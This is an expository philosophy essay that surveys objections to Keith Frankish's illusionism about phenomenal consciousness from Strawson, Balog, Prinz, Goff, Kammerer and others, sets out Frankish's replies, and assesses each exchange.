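# Objections to Keith Frankish's illusionism about consciousness, and his replies

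## What does Frankish deny, and does he deny that we are conscious?

Keith Frankish, a philosopher at the University of Sheffield, coined the name "illusionism" for a view of conscious experience that builds on earlier work by Daniel Dennett, and he is one of its leading defenders. Many philosophers hold that when someone sees a ripe tomato or burns a finger, the experience has a felt quality, such as the redness of seeing red or the hurtfulness of the burn, in addition to what happens in the brain and in behaviour. They call these qualities phenomenal properties, or qualia, and they call an experience that has them phenomenally conscious. Phenomenal realism is the view that experiences really have phenomenal properties. Frankish, as an illusionist, thinks that experiences only seem to have them, because introspection (the mind's access to its own states) misrepresents those states.

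Some critics take Frankish's illusionism as a denial that anyone is conscious, but he rejects that reading. Who is right depends on what he denies, and he has described that differently at different times.

### Three responses to something science cannot explain

In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016), Frankish starts with the more general question of how scientists could respond to something that seems radically inexplicable by existing science, such as psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. They could accept the power as real and radically revise physics to explain it, perhaps by positing psychic forces. They could accept it as real but explain it by a known force such as electromagnetism. Or they could conclude that nobody moves anything by thought and investigate how performers make it look that way.

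The corresponding positions on consciousness are radical realism, conservative realism and illusionism. Radical realists accept phenomenal properties and think that science needs major additions to accommodate them. Frankish includes in this group dualists, who hold that the mind is not physical, and people who appeal to new physics. Conservative realists also accept phenomenal properties, but expect to explain them with present-day cognitive science or modest extensions of it. Most physicalists, who hold that everything is physical, are conservative realists. Illusionists agree with radical realists that phenomenal properties would not fit into the physical world as we know it, and with conservative realists that science needs no major additions. They conclude that there are no phenomenal properties.

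Realists of either sort must explain why brain processes come with phenomenal properties at all, which David Chalmers named the hard problem. Illusionists must instead explain why experiences seem to have phenomenal properties if they have none, which Frankish calls the illusion problem.

Nobody has solved the illusion problem. Gorbachev and Frankish (2025), in *Illusionism and the distortion thesis*, acknowledge that illusionists have no consensus on how introspection distorts, and they map eight candidate patterns without arguing for any one of them. Frankish describes the version he prefers in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* (2024). On this account, each stimulus sets off a large wave of adjustments in attention, expectation, motivation and emotion. Brain systems monitor the wave and build a simplified model of it, which is useful for self-control and communication. People then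 mistake the model for a simple inner quality, much as a computer user might mistake a folder icon for a thing inside the machine.

Many conservative realists hold that phenomenal properties are real physical properties that introspection misrepresents as private, ineffable (impossible to put into words), or intrinsic (belonging to the experience in itself, apart from its causes and effects). Frankish calls this weak illusionism, though he says it could equally be called "weak realism". His own view, strong illusionism, is that there are no phenomenal properties at all.

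To distinguish strong from weak illusionism, Frankish introduces the notion of a quasi-phenomenal property, a physical property that introspection typically misrepresents as phenomenal. Quasi-phenomenal redness, for example, is whatever physical property typically triggers an introspective representation of phenomenal redness. He borrows an illustration from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. Richard Gregory designed a real object that, from just the right angle, looks like a solid Penrose triangle, a figure that cannot exist in three dimensions. Strong illusionists hold that introspection is sensitive only to quasi-phenomenal properties. Weak illusionists need it to be sensitive to something more, since otherwise they are like someone who calls psychokinesis real because conjurors can fake it. Frankish doubts that anyone can say what this something more is if it is not private, ineffable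 or intrinsic.

### The sense in which consciousness exists

Frankish says that whether a strong illusionist denies that we have conscious experiences depends on what "conscious experiences" means. He denies that any experiences have phenomenal properties, but he accepts that we have all the experiences that philosophers characterise as having them, and he offers a different account of their nature. He therefore uses "consciousness" in an inclusive sense, which covers states that might turn out to be phenomenal or only quasi-phenomenal. In that sense, realists and illusionists agree that consciousness exists. He later compared consciousness to a rainbow, which is real as an optical effect of light on water droplets but illusory as a coloured arc standing somewhere in the sky. Closer To Truth's *Frankish’s Illusionism* reproduces the passage.

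Frankish also doesn't expect people to stop talking about how things feel. Someone who sees *King Lear* and calls Lear's anguish heart-breaking is describing a fictional agony, not real anguish or the actor's gestures, and the remark makes sense. Frankish suggests that everyday talk about the quality of experience works the same way, except that most people think the qualities they describe are real.

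The phrase "what it is like" can be read in two ways. Thomas Nagel made it famous in 1974, when he wrote that an organism has conscious mental states if there is something it is like to be that organism. On the usual, phenomenal reading, an experience is like something because it has a qualitative property. Frankish also offers a functional reading, which concerns a mental state's causes and effects. On this reading, an experience is like something for a creature if the creature represents that experience to itself, just as a tree is like something for a creature that represents the tree. He accepts that our experiences are like something in this functional sense, but adds that we represent them inaccurately.

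Zombies are imagined beings that are physical duplicates of people but lack phenomenal consciousness. If nobody has phenomenal consciousness, everybody fits this definition, and Frankish grants that "in this technical sense, we are zombies". But he rejects the usual picture of a zombie, of which Chalmers writes that "all is dark inside". A physical duplicate of a person has that person's introspective mechanisms, so on the functional reading there is something it is like to be a zombie. He says that anyone who imagines zombies as blank inside is imagining creatures with different introspective capacities, which are therefore not physical duplicates of people.

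We can't yet easily judge how much the concession weakens his position. Being a zombie is nothing to worry about if representational processes are enough for an inner life like ours, but if they aren't, he has admitted something dreadful. Frankish observes that it is easy to say they are enough, and that illusionists still have to show how, which means solving the illusion problem.

### The charge of word play

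Galen Strawson finds this evasive. In "The Consciousness Deniers", a 2018 essay in *The New York Review of Books*, he remarks that most people who deny consciousness also deny that they deny it. They agree that consciousness exists, but use the word to mean something that specifically excludes qualia. He compares them to believers in a Pizza Theory, on which consciousness is just pizza. The theory formally allows that consciousness exists, since pizza exists, but Strawson argues that anyone who holds it denies consciousness, because we know what experience is and know that it isn't just pizza. He admits that this begs the question against his opponents, but thinks that doing so is sometimes the correct response. His objection doesn't depend on dualism, since he takes experience to be wholly physical.

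The essay attacks Dennett, not Frankish, but the charge applies to Frankish too. Strawson restated it in a later article, and Frankish discussed that version in 2024. In it, Strawson says that Dennett "looking-glasses" the word "consciousness", which is to say that he uses it so that what he means by it excludes what it actually means.

Frankish replies that what people ordinarily mean by "consciousness" is an empirical question. Perhaps many of them think of it as irreducibly subjective, available only to the person who has it. Illusionists expect this, since they hold that our psychology disposes us to think that way. But it doesn't follow that people are right. Hippocrates didn't deny that people had seizures when he proposed that epilepsy, the "sacred disease", was not a divine affliction, and biologists didn't deny that people were alive when they gave up the vital force.

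The reply works only if both parties are talking about the same thing, as Frankish recognizes. People could argue over the nature of epilepsy because they agreed on which cases were cases of it. A realist who stipulates that "conscious state" means an irreducibly subjective state is no more persuasive than someone who stipulates that "epilepsy" means a disease of divine origin. Frankish proposes to identify the states by examples instead. If someone punches him on the nose, he enters a state that he strongly dislikes and has learned to call pain, and that is the kind of state in dispute. An injured, whimpering dog is in such a state too. Other examples are the states people enter when they look at a ripe banana, smell gorgonzola or taste Marmite. If the realist prefers, both sides can pick out the same states as the ones we describe as being "like something" to undergo. Realists say that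 these states have an irreducibly subjective aspect, which illusionists deny.

This answers the pizza comparison, at least. The Pizza Theory fails the test of examples because no pizza is present when someone gets punched on the nose, whereas a complicated functional state of the victim certainly is. So Frankish has not changed the subject in the way that the Pizza Theorist has.

Frankish's comparison with Hippocrates on epilepsy is less decisive than he suggests. Divine origin was a theory about what caused seizures, and people could reject it and still point to the seizures. The hurtfulness of pain does not look like a theory about pain. A realist will say that it is the very thing we point to, so an account without it leaves out the pain itself and covers only what accompanies it. *Are Feels Real?*, a critical essay on Frankish's view, similarly objects that it seems contradictory to say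 that pain feels a certain way but has no qualitative character. Frankish would answer that "how pain feels" refers to something real, the pattern of reactions, which introspection presents as a simple quality. Strawson would reject this answer because he holds that having an experience is enough to know what it is. The epilepsy comparison can't settle their disagreement, because nobody thinks that having a seizure reveals the nature of epilepsy.

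### Definitions that both sides can accept

Two commentators on Frankish's 2016 article tried to define consciousness by example, as he later did himself. They thought this would support realism. Frankish sets out their arguments in his reply, *Not Disillusioned* (2016).

Frankish challenged realists to produce a concept of phenomenal consciousness that is substantive but free of dubious theoretical commitments. In response, Eric Schwitzgebel lists uncontentious cases of states that are conscious and states that are not, and defines phenomenal consciousness as "the most folk-psychologically obvious thing or feature" that the positive cases have and the negative ones lack. Frankish is happy with the definition, and says it picks out an important kind, the one that theories of consciousness should be about. But because the definition makes no theoretical commitments, an illusionist can accept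 it too. The obvious shared feature could be the possession of properties that dispose us to judge that our experiences are phenomenal. So Schwitzgebel has given a neutral description of what needs explaining, which Frankish values, but has not met the challenge.

Martine Nida-Rümelin first objects to the usual vocabulary. She argues that the relevant properties belong to people and other subjects, not to their experiences, and she calls them experiential properties. She picks them out by first pointing to examples, such as suffering pain, feeling sad or being visually presented with blueness, and then identifying the feature the examples share. The metaphors and provisional descriptions she uses to do this assume nothing about what that feature is. An illusionist must then say either that the examples share no such feature or that nobody ever has an experiential property, and she finds both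 options unattractive.

Frankish takes neither option. He accepts both steps (with a small doubt about "visually presented with blueness") and says that there is a shared feature, which is roughly the property of having a cluster of introspective representations and dispositions that create the illusion of acquaintance with some intrinsic quality. This isn't the feature she has in mind, but he argues that she can't rule it out, because she picks out the feature by pointing to it rather than describing it. He is willing to call this a very weak realism that fits what illusionists believe exists.

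This seems right as a reply to an argument from reference, because pointing at a thing does not tell you what it is. Frankish's proposal that the examples share a cluster of introspective states is less convincing. An animal that cannot introspect would lack those states, yet one of his own examples from 2024 is a whimpering dog. By then he had removed introspection from his account of consciousness. He now holds that consciousness consists in the perceptual and reactive processes themselves, and that monitoring them only adds the belief that they have a further, phenomenal aspect. This allows the dog to be conscious, but it also means that the illusion is no longer what makes a state conscious, even in us.

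Even if everyone accepts the examples and agrees that they share a feature, they can still disagree about the nature of that feature. Chalmers thinks a physical duplicate of a person could lack it, and Nida-Rümelin thinks our awareness of it leaves no room for illusion. Frankish thinks that a physical duplicate could not lack it, that someone could be wrong about its nature while attending to it, and that science could describe it completely from outside. These disagreements are about minds, and changing the vocabulary would not resolve them. Frankish can accept Schwitzgebel's definition because it leaves all three points open.

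### What exactly is the illusionist denying?

How Frankish differs from conservative realists is less clear, because they may give some of the same answers as he does. The difference depends largely on what "phenomenal property" means, and Pete Mandik doubts that it means much. In *Meta-Illusionism & Qualia Quietism* (2016), he complains that philosophers explain the term through a small circle of other technical terms. Realists can instead explain it by asking people to look inward and notice properties like *that*, but Mandik thinks illusionists can't, because they say there are no such properties to notice.

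Frankish answers that people learn the concept through a kind of language game. They attend to how coffee smells, wonder where the colour of an after-image is, imagine zombies, hear that science locates colours "in" us, and pick up claims that the qualities are private or ineffable. Illusionists can point inward too, but they take themselves to be pointing to something that the mind represents and that does not exist. Frankish allows that the resulting concept may not be fully coherent, but he thinks it has enough content for a denial to be meaningful.

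His own account of that content has changed. In 2016 he described phenomenal properties as above all anomalous, meaning radically inexplicable within the established scientific worldview. In his 2023 article *What Is Illusionism?*, he emphasised that such properties could not be characterised functionally. In a footnote to the 2024 article, he notes both formulations and replaces them, saying he has "come to think that irreducible subjectivity is the heart of the matter". He defines phenomenal realism there as a commitment to mental properties that exist only for their subject and that no functional analysis captures. Frankish (2025), in *Closing the Cartesian Bureau de Change*, keeps to this, describing qualia as intrinsic feels that nobody else can observe and that third-person terms cannot characterise. He adds that we can't get together and point to uncontroversial examples of qualia,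 as we can with koalas. He affirms pains but rejects qualia because we can point to uncontroversial examples of pains.

The changes matter because they affect whose views Frankish is denying. All the formulations contradict Chalmers. Jesse Prinz, a physicalist, identifies phenomenal properties with physical ones and, as Frankish reads him, takes them to be intrinsic, so denying that any properties escape functional characterisation seems to contradict him. It is less clear whether denying irreducibly subjective properties does. Prinz thinks that having an experience gives a kind of knowledge of it that science can't provide, but on his view the property known is still a property of neural states, and one might expect a neuroscientist to be able to detect it.

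Katalin Balog is the most awkward case for Frankish's 2024 formulation, because it may not apply to her. She is a physicalist who holds that experiences really have phenomenal character, and she attributes the apparent gulf between that character and the brain to the peculiar concepts we use to think about it. On her account, the concept we apply to a present pain consists partly of the pain itself. In *Illusionism's discontent*, Balog labels Frankish's position "conservative eliminativism" and contrasts it with her own non-eliminativist physicalism. Frankish says in a footnote that he is not sure whether she would endorse irreducibly subjective properties. If she would not, she can accept all of the illusionist's current denials and still consider herself a realist.

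Frankish argues that physicalist realists must either explain how a physical property could be accessible from only one point of view, or give up irreducible subjectivity and explain how their realism differs from illusionism. James Tartaglia, an illusionist who rejects physicalism, agrees in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* that no intermediate position is tenable. Conservative realists make the opposite objection. Balog argues that a functional analysis of what experience is like would make Frankish a conservative realist, and Prinz also thinks that illusionism tends to collapse into his own view. Frankish replies that he is not analysing our current notion of what experience is like. He thinks we might one day replace it with a functional one, but that this would no more vindicate phenomenal properties than explaining a conjuring trick vindicates magic.

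Frankish and Balog both believe that only physical states are there to be introspected, but they still disagree about how far to trust introspection. Balog thinks an experience has its phenomenal character whether or not anyone is thinking about it, and that simply having the experience puts us in touch with that character. Frankish asks how we could be aware of something we don't represent to ourselves, and holds that when we do represent it, we get it wrong.

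The disagreement between Frankish and a more modest physicalist might be even smaller. Frankish points out that when scientists learned that colours depend on the mind, they kept calling things coloured but changed their account of what colours are. We could likewise keep the term "phenomenal property" and use it for quasi-phenomenal properties. He advises against this in scientific work because the term is so closely tied to dualist intuitions that keeping it would invite confusion. A physicalist who thought the risk worth taking would disagree with him about little more than terminology.

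## Must an illusion of experience itself be an experience?

Many critics think Frankish's appeal to illusion defeats itself, because they believe that for an experience to seem a certain way is the same as for it to feel that way. Frankish quotes the philosopher John Searle, who wrote in 1997 that with consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality". Searle concluded that if it seems to someone exactly as though she is having conscious experiences, then she is having them.

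In *The Realist Dilemma*, Beghetto (2024) calls this premise "No-Gap" and argues that refuting illusionism is harder than most realists suppose, because illusionists can reject the premise. But critics still press the objection. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing whether AI systems are conscious, presents it as a "bootstrapping problem": having the impression of being in pain is already an experience, so the illusion seems to presuppose what the illusionist denies.

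### Two senses of "seeming"

Suppose someone looks at a lawn and her experience seems to have a felt quality. Frankish follows Joseph Levine in calling this supposed quality "greenish", to distinguish it from the green of the grass. Searle's premise implies that if her experience seems greenish, it is greenish.

Frankish thinks the answer depends on what "seeming to have a greenish experience" means. If it means having an introspective experience that feels just as a greenish experience feels, the critic is trivially right, since whatever feels greenish has a greenish feel. But illusionists mean only that someone introspectively represents herself as having a greenish experience. She could do this without having one, because representations can be false. In 2024 Frankish made the point explicit by defining "illusion" functionally. On his definition, someone is under the illusion of introspecting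 a thing if she reacts psychologically just as she would if she really were introspecting it, which includes being disposed to believe that it is real.

A critic can ask how the introspective representation depicts greenishness. If it must itself be greenish, as a painter needs green paint to show a green field, then the mind contains a felt quality after all, in the representation. Frankish replies that it need not be greenish. He thinks an introspective state's causes and functional role determine what it represents, so it can represent greenishness without having it, just as the word "green" can stand for a colour without being printed in it.

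Derk Pereboom, who has his own account of how introspection might misrepresent experience, prefers to concede that the introspective representation also seems to have a felt quality, and to treat that as a further illusion. Frankish agrees with Pereboom that this doesn't start an endless series of illusions, because states seem to have phenomenal properties only when someone introspects them, and nobody can introspect her own introspecting indefinitely. But Frankish still finds the proposal puzzling, because he sees no reason why a representation of an experience should feel like the experience.

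The critic may insist that representing oneself as having a greenish experience is very different from actually having one. Frankish answers that this difference is exactly what the two sides are arguing about. He seems right about the logic. No-Gap is trivial on the reading that illusionists don't intend. On the reading they do intend, it denies illusionism, so it can't be an independent argument against the view.

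Falling back on a modest definition of phenomenal consciousness may not help realists either. François Kammerer, a philosopher who defends illusionism, argues in *Defining consciousness and denying its existence* (2025) that strong illusionism remains tenable even under the supposedly innocent definitions.

### Can something seem to seem green?

Another version of the objection starts from how people weaken a claim when they become less sure of it. Suppose someone says that there is a green patch on the wall, then wonders about the lighting and says only that there seems to be one. She can't sensibly weaken the claim again by saying that there seems to seem to be one, because her second claim already expressed all the caution she could want. Frankish says that remarks by Martine Nida-Rümelin suggested this version to him, though she might not endorse his wording.

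He grants that we have no everyday procedure for correcting sincere and attentive reports of experience, and that we treat them as authoritative, but he doubts that this authority comes from knowledge. Following Dennett, he compares it to a storyteller's authority over a fiction. If a novelist writes that the hero rides a grey horse, no reader can correct her, because she invented the horse.

Amber Ross, another of the 2016 commentators, gives a reason to take this comparison seriously. As Frankish reports her argument, real properties do not depend on what we believe about them, so if a person's beliefs help determine what her experience is like, its character resembles the content of a fiction. Frankish adds Dennett's example of change blindness, in which people can fail to notice an image repeatedly changing colour if a brief masking stimulus separates the presentations. Dennett asks what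 realists would say about their own phenomenal properties if this happened to them. If the properties changed each time the image did, people can be wrong about them. If they changed only once the person noticed, they seem to be products of her judgement. If the realist doesn't know which happened, it is unclear what could settle the matter.

Realists can accept that phenomenal properties change unnoticed by limiting No-Gap to experiences that a person is attending to. In *The Abolition of Phenomena*, Balog (2023) allows reasonable doubts about introspection of, for example, our motives or the quality of peripheral vision, but not about an experience someone is currently attending to. With this restriction, change blindness no longer threatens No-Gap, and the greenish experience remains a problem for illusionists.

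### How a concept can track what it misrepresents

Someone might accept that introspection makes mistakes but doubt that it could be as wrong as illusionism requires. Tartaglia, though an illusionist himself, finds it implausible that our concepts of felt qualities represent brain states at all, because the concepts would misrepresent those states so radically. Frankish replies with the example of Gregory's imitation Penrose triangle, which Humphrey calls the Gregundrum. When someone mistakes a Gregundrum for a real Penrose triangle, her concept depicts something impossible, but it responds to an ordinary, ungainly structure.

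The mistaken concept can even be useful. Suppose she had to sort Gregundra from similar structures that don't create the illusion. The best test would be whether an object looked to her like a Penrose triangle. Frankish thinks she could not sort them using an accurate visual concept, because Gregundra have nothing else in common that sets them apart. Concepts of felt qualities may work the same way. They may pick out a mixed set of physical states that are useful for us to track but have in common only that they trigger the concept.

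This is a good answer to Tartaglia, since it shows that a concept can be both reliable and radically wrong. It is a weaker answer to Searle, because realists will say that seeing the Gregundrum as a triangle is itself an experience with a felt quality, so the example doesn't show that something can appear to a person without her feeling anything. To show that, Frankish needs representation alone to be enough for something to appear to her.

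### Who is the audience?

Illusions seem to need an observer. Dennett used the term "Cartesian theatre" for an imaginary place in the brain where perceptual information comes together and is watched by an inner observer. Illusionists deny that any such place or observer exists, but they may appear to need both for the illusion to occur.

Frankish accepts that a system or set of processes may generate introspective representations, but he denies that anything inside the head has to observe them. Perceptual representations affect us without an inner observer, and he sees no reason why introspective representations should need one. In his view, many unintelligent subsystems share the work of reacting to the representation, or of "being impressed by the illusion". The only unified audience is the whole organism, or at least its central nervous system.

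Frankish allows for something like an inner display. Humphrey has proposed that evolution shaped feedback loops in the brain into a kind of magic show, which gives creatures a new interest in their own existence. Frankish says that this show would have no phenomenal properties, although the brain would represent it as having them. The show also would not repeat information that the brain already had, because the loops are new activity, and the brain must monitor this activity for it to have psychological effects. There might also be many small shows rather than one main one.

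Split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the hemispheres, may pose a problem for this account. Both hemispheres show signs of consciousness, so on an illusionist view each must be able to introspect and be subject to the illusion. Nicole Marinsek and Michael Gazzaniga review the experiments and tentatively conclude that both hemispheres meet these conditions. Frankish welcomes this conclusion. For him, a conscious subject is roughly a system that represents its own mental activity and uses those representations to adjust it, and one person may contain several such systems.

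### Are seemings feelings or beliefs?

In *Against Illusionism* (2016), Prinz asks what sort of mental state a seeming could be. Frankish presents the argument as a dilemma for illusionists: either seemings are phenomenal states, in which case illusionists have not eliminated phenomenal properties, or they are beliefs, which are too coarse to account for the richness of experience. Someone looking at a hedge can see many more shades of green than she has concepts for, and it is hard to see how her beliefs could include them all.

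Frankish suspects that beliefs account for more of the illusion than we imagine. He notes elsewhere that our sense of a uniformly rich and detailed visual field may be partly a cognitive illusion, built from expectations about what vision provides. But his main answer is that the dilemma leaves out states that are fine-grained without being phenomenal. Vision already produces detailed representations of colour and shape, which illusionists define functionally. Introspection might use that detail by representing a felt quality as the phenomenal property that goes with *this* sensory content. Alternatively, the brain might monitor itself through something like an inner sense, which produces a caricature of its activity. He admits that this is "hand-waving" but thinks it is enough to block an objection made before any evidence is available.

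That seems fair, because Prinz's argument works only if those are the only two options. Nothing in the idea of a detailed representation requires it to have a felt quality. A digital photograph stores fine differences of shade, for example, and no one supposes that the file has one.

Prinz also suggests that explaining the illusion may be as hard as explaining consciousness itself. Frankish replies that things that seem magical are usually easier to fake than to produce, and that the difference grows the more magical they seem. He thinks we resist applying this to consciousness because we assume that the illusion would have to be as magical as the reality, which is No-Gap again.

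### Does thought depend on consciousness?

The replies so far assume that a mind can represent things without being phenomenally conscious. Philip Goff (2016), in *Is Realism about Consciousness Compatible with a Scientifically Respectable World View?*, questions that assumption. Illusionists say people falsely believe they have phenomenal properties, and beliefs are thoughts. A growing number of philosophers hold that thoughts, and perhaps all mental representations, are identical with forms of phenomenal consciousness or directly constituted by them. If they are right, illusionism contradicts itself, because it accepts that there are thoughts but denies the phenomenal consciousness they consist of.

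Goff thinks there is strong reason to accept this view of thought, but he doesn't argue for it in the paper. He notes that Frankish hasn't defended the opposite assumption either, then grants that assumption for the sake of argument. In his reply, Frankish answers Goff's other points but not this one. In the 2024 article he again starts from a functional approach to mental states, without defending it against this challenge.

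Frankish can't answer Goff by distinguishing two senses of "seeming", because Goff is targeting the representational sense, on which Frankish relies. But the argument depends on the premise that thought is essentially connected with consciousness, and Goff himself says the dominant view in analytic philosophy is that it isn't. Many realists can't easily use the argument either, because anyone who thinks a zombie would have beliefs, as some defenders of the zombie argument allow, already accepts that beliefs can exist without phenomenal consciousness.

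### Balog's argument from phenomenal concepts

Balog tries to derive the contradiction from the way we think about our own experiences. A person uses what Balog calls a direct phenomenal concept when she attends to an experience she is having. If she tells the dentist "I am not in pain", she uses only an indirect concept, since she can think this without being in pain. But when she attends to a toothache and thinks about how it feels, the ache is part of her thought and helps determine what the thought is about. On Balog's view, no one can use the direct concept without having the experience.

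Balog argues from this that illusionism is false a priori, meaning that reflection alone can show it to be false. Let *q* be a phenomenal experience that I am now attending to.

1. My introspective thought about *q* works by containing *q*, so it leaves no distance between the concept and the experience.
2. An illusionist in my position has to say: "I am aware of what appears to be q but q doesn't exist".
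3. I form the expression "what appears to be *q*" through my awareness of that very appearance. So an experience that appears to be *q* exists.
4. With experiences, appearance and reality come to the same thing. So *q* exists, and what the illusionist says is false.

She compares this to Descartes' Cogito, his argument that he could not be deluded about whether he was thinking. She says that when she reflects on her thought that new intelligent species might come into being, she can't be wrong that she is having that thought, or suppose that she is really thinking about maple syrup.

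Balog suspects that illusionism sounds plausible only because illusionists describe introspection from outside, in terms of representations and functional roles. She concedes that the claim isn't false a priori in those terms, but thinks it is still false. She compares it to "water is not H₂O". Reflection alone doesn't refute that sentence, but it expresses the same proposition as "water is not water", which reflection does refute, so both are false.

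The weak point is the fourth step, which repeats No-Gap. The first three steps establish at most that some state exists and that it appears to be *q*. Illusionists can agree, since they deny only that this state has phenomenal properties. In his 2016 reply to an earlier version of Balog's account, Frankish pointed out that a concept could contain a state that is not phenomenal, such as a belief, and he allowed that our concepts of sensory states might work like that. The comparison with water doesn't justify the fourth step, since it helps only if the first-person version of illusionism is already known to be false.

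Frankish also doubts that containment explains how a concept refers to anything, since putting iron filings into a representation wouldn't make it represent iron. Georges Rey, another illusionist, argues that some mechanism would have to detect the features of the contained experience and pass them on to the rest of the mind. That mechanism would then need its own way of representing felt qualities, and illusionists could use the same explanation without supposing that the qualities exist. Balog herself says that a concept of atoms doesn't mean *atom* because it is made of atoms. She holds that phenomenal concepts are different because containing the experience helps to fix their meaning, but Frankish complains that she doesn't say what else is involved.

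### Representing a quality that nothing has

Balog has another argument, which doesn't depend on No-Gap. If nothing has phenomenal properties, our concepts of them either refer to properties that nothing has or refer to no properties at all. In the first case, Balog says, it would take a miracle for everyone to have concepts that refer to so many vivid qualities that never occur. In the second, our introspective representations would be meaningless "mental junk", which they don't appear to be. We can explain the concept of a unicorn as a combination of concepts of real things, such as horses and horns. She thinks we can't explain the concept of pain's hurtfulness this way, because it is simple and direct.

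Frankish accepts that illusionism fits badly with theories on which a concept gets its content from causal contact with the thing it represents. He prefers to say that the content of a phenomenal concept depends on its role in the mind, including its connections with other concepts, sensory and introspective representations, associations, and dispositions to behave.

Frankish also suggests that phenomenal concepts may be hybrids. One part would be a general idea of a simple, intrinsic and immediately known property of experience, which people might be born with, work out for themselves or learn from their culture. The other part would be an ability to recognise a particular type of sensory state when it occurs. Together they yield a concept such as "*this* kind of phenomenal property". This ability is real, but it picks out a complex physical property rather than a simple, intrinsic one,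 so the combined concept refers to nothing. He compares this to a credulous guest at a séance who points and says "that kind of ectoplasm". She is pointing at something and her words make sense, but they don't refer to anything because there is no ectoplasm.

If phenomenal concepts are hybrids, they have parts, like the concept of a unicorn, and Balog is wrong that they are simple. Frankish cites pain asymbolia as some evidence of this hidden structure. People with the condition recognise their pains but no longer find them unpleasant, which suggests that our ordinary concept of pain includes an emotional component that theirs may lack. He also denies that a concept has to refer to something to be worth having. He suspects that phenomenal concepts are inconsistent, but thinks they could still help us express how stimuli affect us and keep track of our own sensory states.

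These suggestions make the "junk" half of the dilemma less threatening, but they don't yet explain the particular content of each concept. The séance guest can base her idea of ectoplasm on the look of something she sees, such as a piece of cheesecloth. Our concept of a greenish experience has to get its detail from sensory representations and our reactions to them, and Frankish has not shown how these produce the conviction that we are aware of *that* quality in particular. Balog has found a serious gap in the theory here, though not a contradiction. In 2023 she still regarded his appeal to functional roles as little more than hand-waving. Frankish had already granted in 2016 that a theory of content for phenomenal concepts would be a major challenge, but he added that realists who appeal to direct acquaintance leave that relation unexplained too.

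### Why is this illusion so hard to imagine?

Kammerer thinks illusionists have been too quick to treat consciousness like any other illusion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Anyone who measures them can accept that they are equal, even though they still look unequal. But in *The illusion of conscious experience*, Kammerer (2019) observes that people find it hard even to entertain the idea that phenomenal consciousness is an illusion. He calls the task of explaining this difficulty the illusion meta-problem.

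Illusionism is hard to accept because we are very sure we are conscious and also struggle to imagine being wrong about it. Kammerer (2018), in *Can you believe it?*, points out that he is also very sure he has two hands, yet he can easily imagine being wrong, for example because he is dreaming. But when he looks at a friend's red dress and tries to suppose that he only seems to be having a visual experience of it, he gets stuck, because seeming to have the experience appears to be enough for having it. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano compares resistance to his own theory with people's early resistance to Newton's discovery that white light is a mixture of colours. Kammerer replies that even before people believed Newton, they could imagine that white light was not as it looked.

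He thinks we can imagine being wrong about our experiences. In one well-known example, a blindfolded student at a fraternity initiation expects a razor at his throat, feels an icicle and briefly judges that he is in pain. We easily understand this mistake. The problem, he thinks, is that we are baffled by the idea that everything could seem to the student just as if he were in pain when he was not.

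Frankish accepts a weak version of No-Gap, on which an accurate introspective representation of a felt quality and an inaccurate one are no different from the subject's point of view. Kammerer objects that a claim that illusionists can accept can't explain why people find illusionism absurd. Illusionists have to explain why we are so drawn to the strong version, which they think is false.

Kammerer's own explanation, as Frankish summarises it, is that introspection relies on an innate theory of how minds know things. According to this theory, someone who has a deceptive experience of a thing is affected just as she would be by an accurate one, except that the thing is absent. A hallucinated dagger fits this description, but being affected just as one would be by an accurate experience *of a pain* includes having the pain, so an illusory pain would have to be both present and absent. If Kammerer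 is right, the apparent contradiction comes from our everyday concept of illusion, and illusionists can avoid it by using a technical concept, such as that of a false representation that the mind produces systematically and that persists when we know it to be false.

Frankish finds this promising, though he acknowledges that it would not show that illusionism is true. Realists can accept Kammerer's account of how people ordinarily think about illusions and still hold that we know our experiences by direct acquaintance, with no representation in between that could be false.

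## Is the existence of experience too certain to be argued away?

Even if illusionism is coherent, realists can object that it denies the data. They say the hurtfulness of a burn is one of the things a theory of consciousness has to explain, not something we infer to explain something else, as physicists inferred the electron. On their view, a theory on which nothing has this hurtfulness leaves out part of its subject. Chalmers made this objection in 1996, and Frankish calls it the most basic objection to illusionism.

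### Does a datum have to be certain?

Frankish accepts that people's introspective reports are data. Together the reports describe an inner world of felt qualities, and a science of consciousness has to explain why people describe such a world. But he denies that scientists have to accept the reports as true. Scientists can revise any observation in light of theory, and he thinks this includes observations of their own minds.

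A realist might answer that this case is different because we can't be wrong about it. Frankish argues that this requires a special kind of access to experience. Because any causal process can go wrong, the access would have to be acquaintance, a direct, non-causal awareness that involves no representation. Shabasson (2024) explains in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience* that many realists follow Bertrand Russell in thinking that we know our experiences this way. Shabasson quotes Chalmers's 1997 claim that we can't even conceive of someone having a red experience without being in some epistemic contact with it.

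Goff objects that data don't usually have to be certain. Frankish agrees, but points out that scientists are prepared to question uncertain data when they have theoretical reasons to. If realists claim less than certainty for introspection, they have to weigh it against the case for illusionism, which Frankish is happy to do. Goff's point still helps realists, because a datum can be open to question in principle and yet be more secure than any theory that conflicts with it. Chalmers's best-known argument against illusionism relies on this point. Realists who want to claim certainty have to appeal to acquaintance with experience.

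### What acquaintance costs

Frankish argues that acquaintance could not influence what we think or say. To think about an experience, a person has to represent it, and representations can be wrong, so acquaintance does not make her thoughts about the experience certain. He imagines a "representational zombie", a creature that has phenomenal properties but no introspective representations of them. It would be acquainted with its pain but could not believe that it was in pain, remember the pain or react to it emotionally.

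Chalmers (2018) gives a partial answer in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*. He holds that an experience can be part of a belief about it, and that acquaintance justifies such beliefs whatever caused them. On this view, acquaintance can support a belief without having any effect on the believer. But if it has no effect, a person would insist that she was acquainted with her pain whether or not she was. Her insistence therefore gives nobody else a reason to believe her, and she can reply only that her own evidence is the pain itself.

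Acquaintance also seems to separate how an experience feels from how we react to it, because realists don't claim to be acquainted with all the reactions and associations an experience sets off. Dennett used the example of someone who stops enjoying his usual coffee and can't tell whether the taste has changed or only his liking for it. Frankish thinks such examples suggest that our reactions help shape what an experience is like for us. If a realist replies that reactions affect only our judgements about the taste, then what an experience is like can differ systematically from what we think it is like, which realists appealed to acquaintance to rule out.

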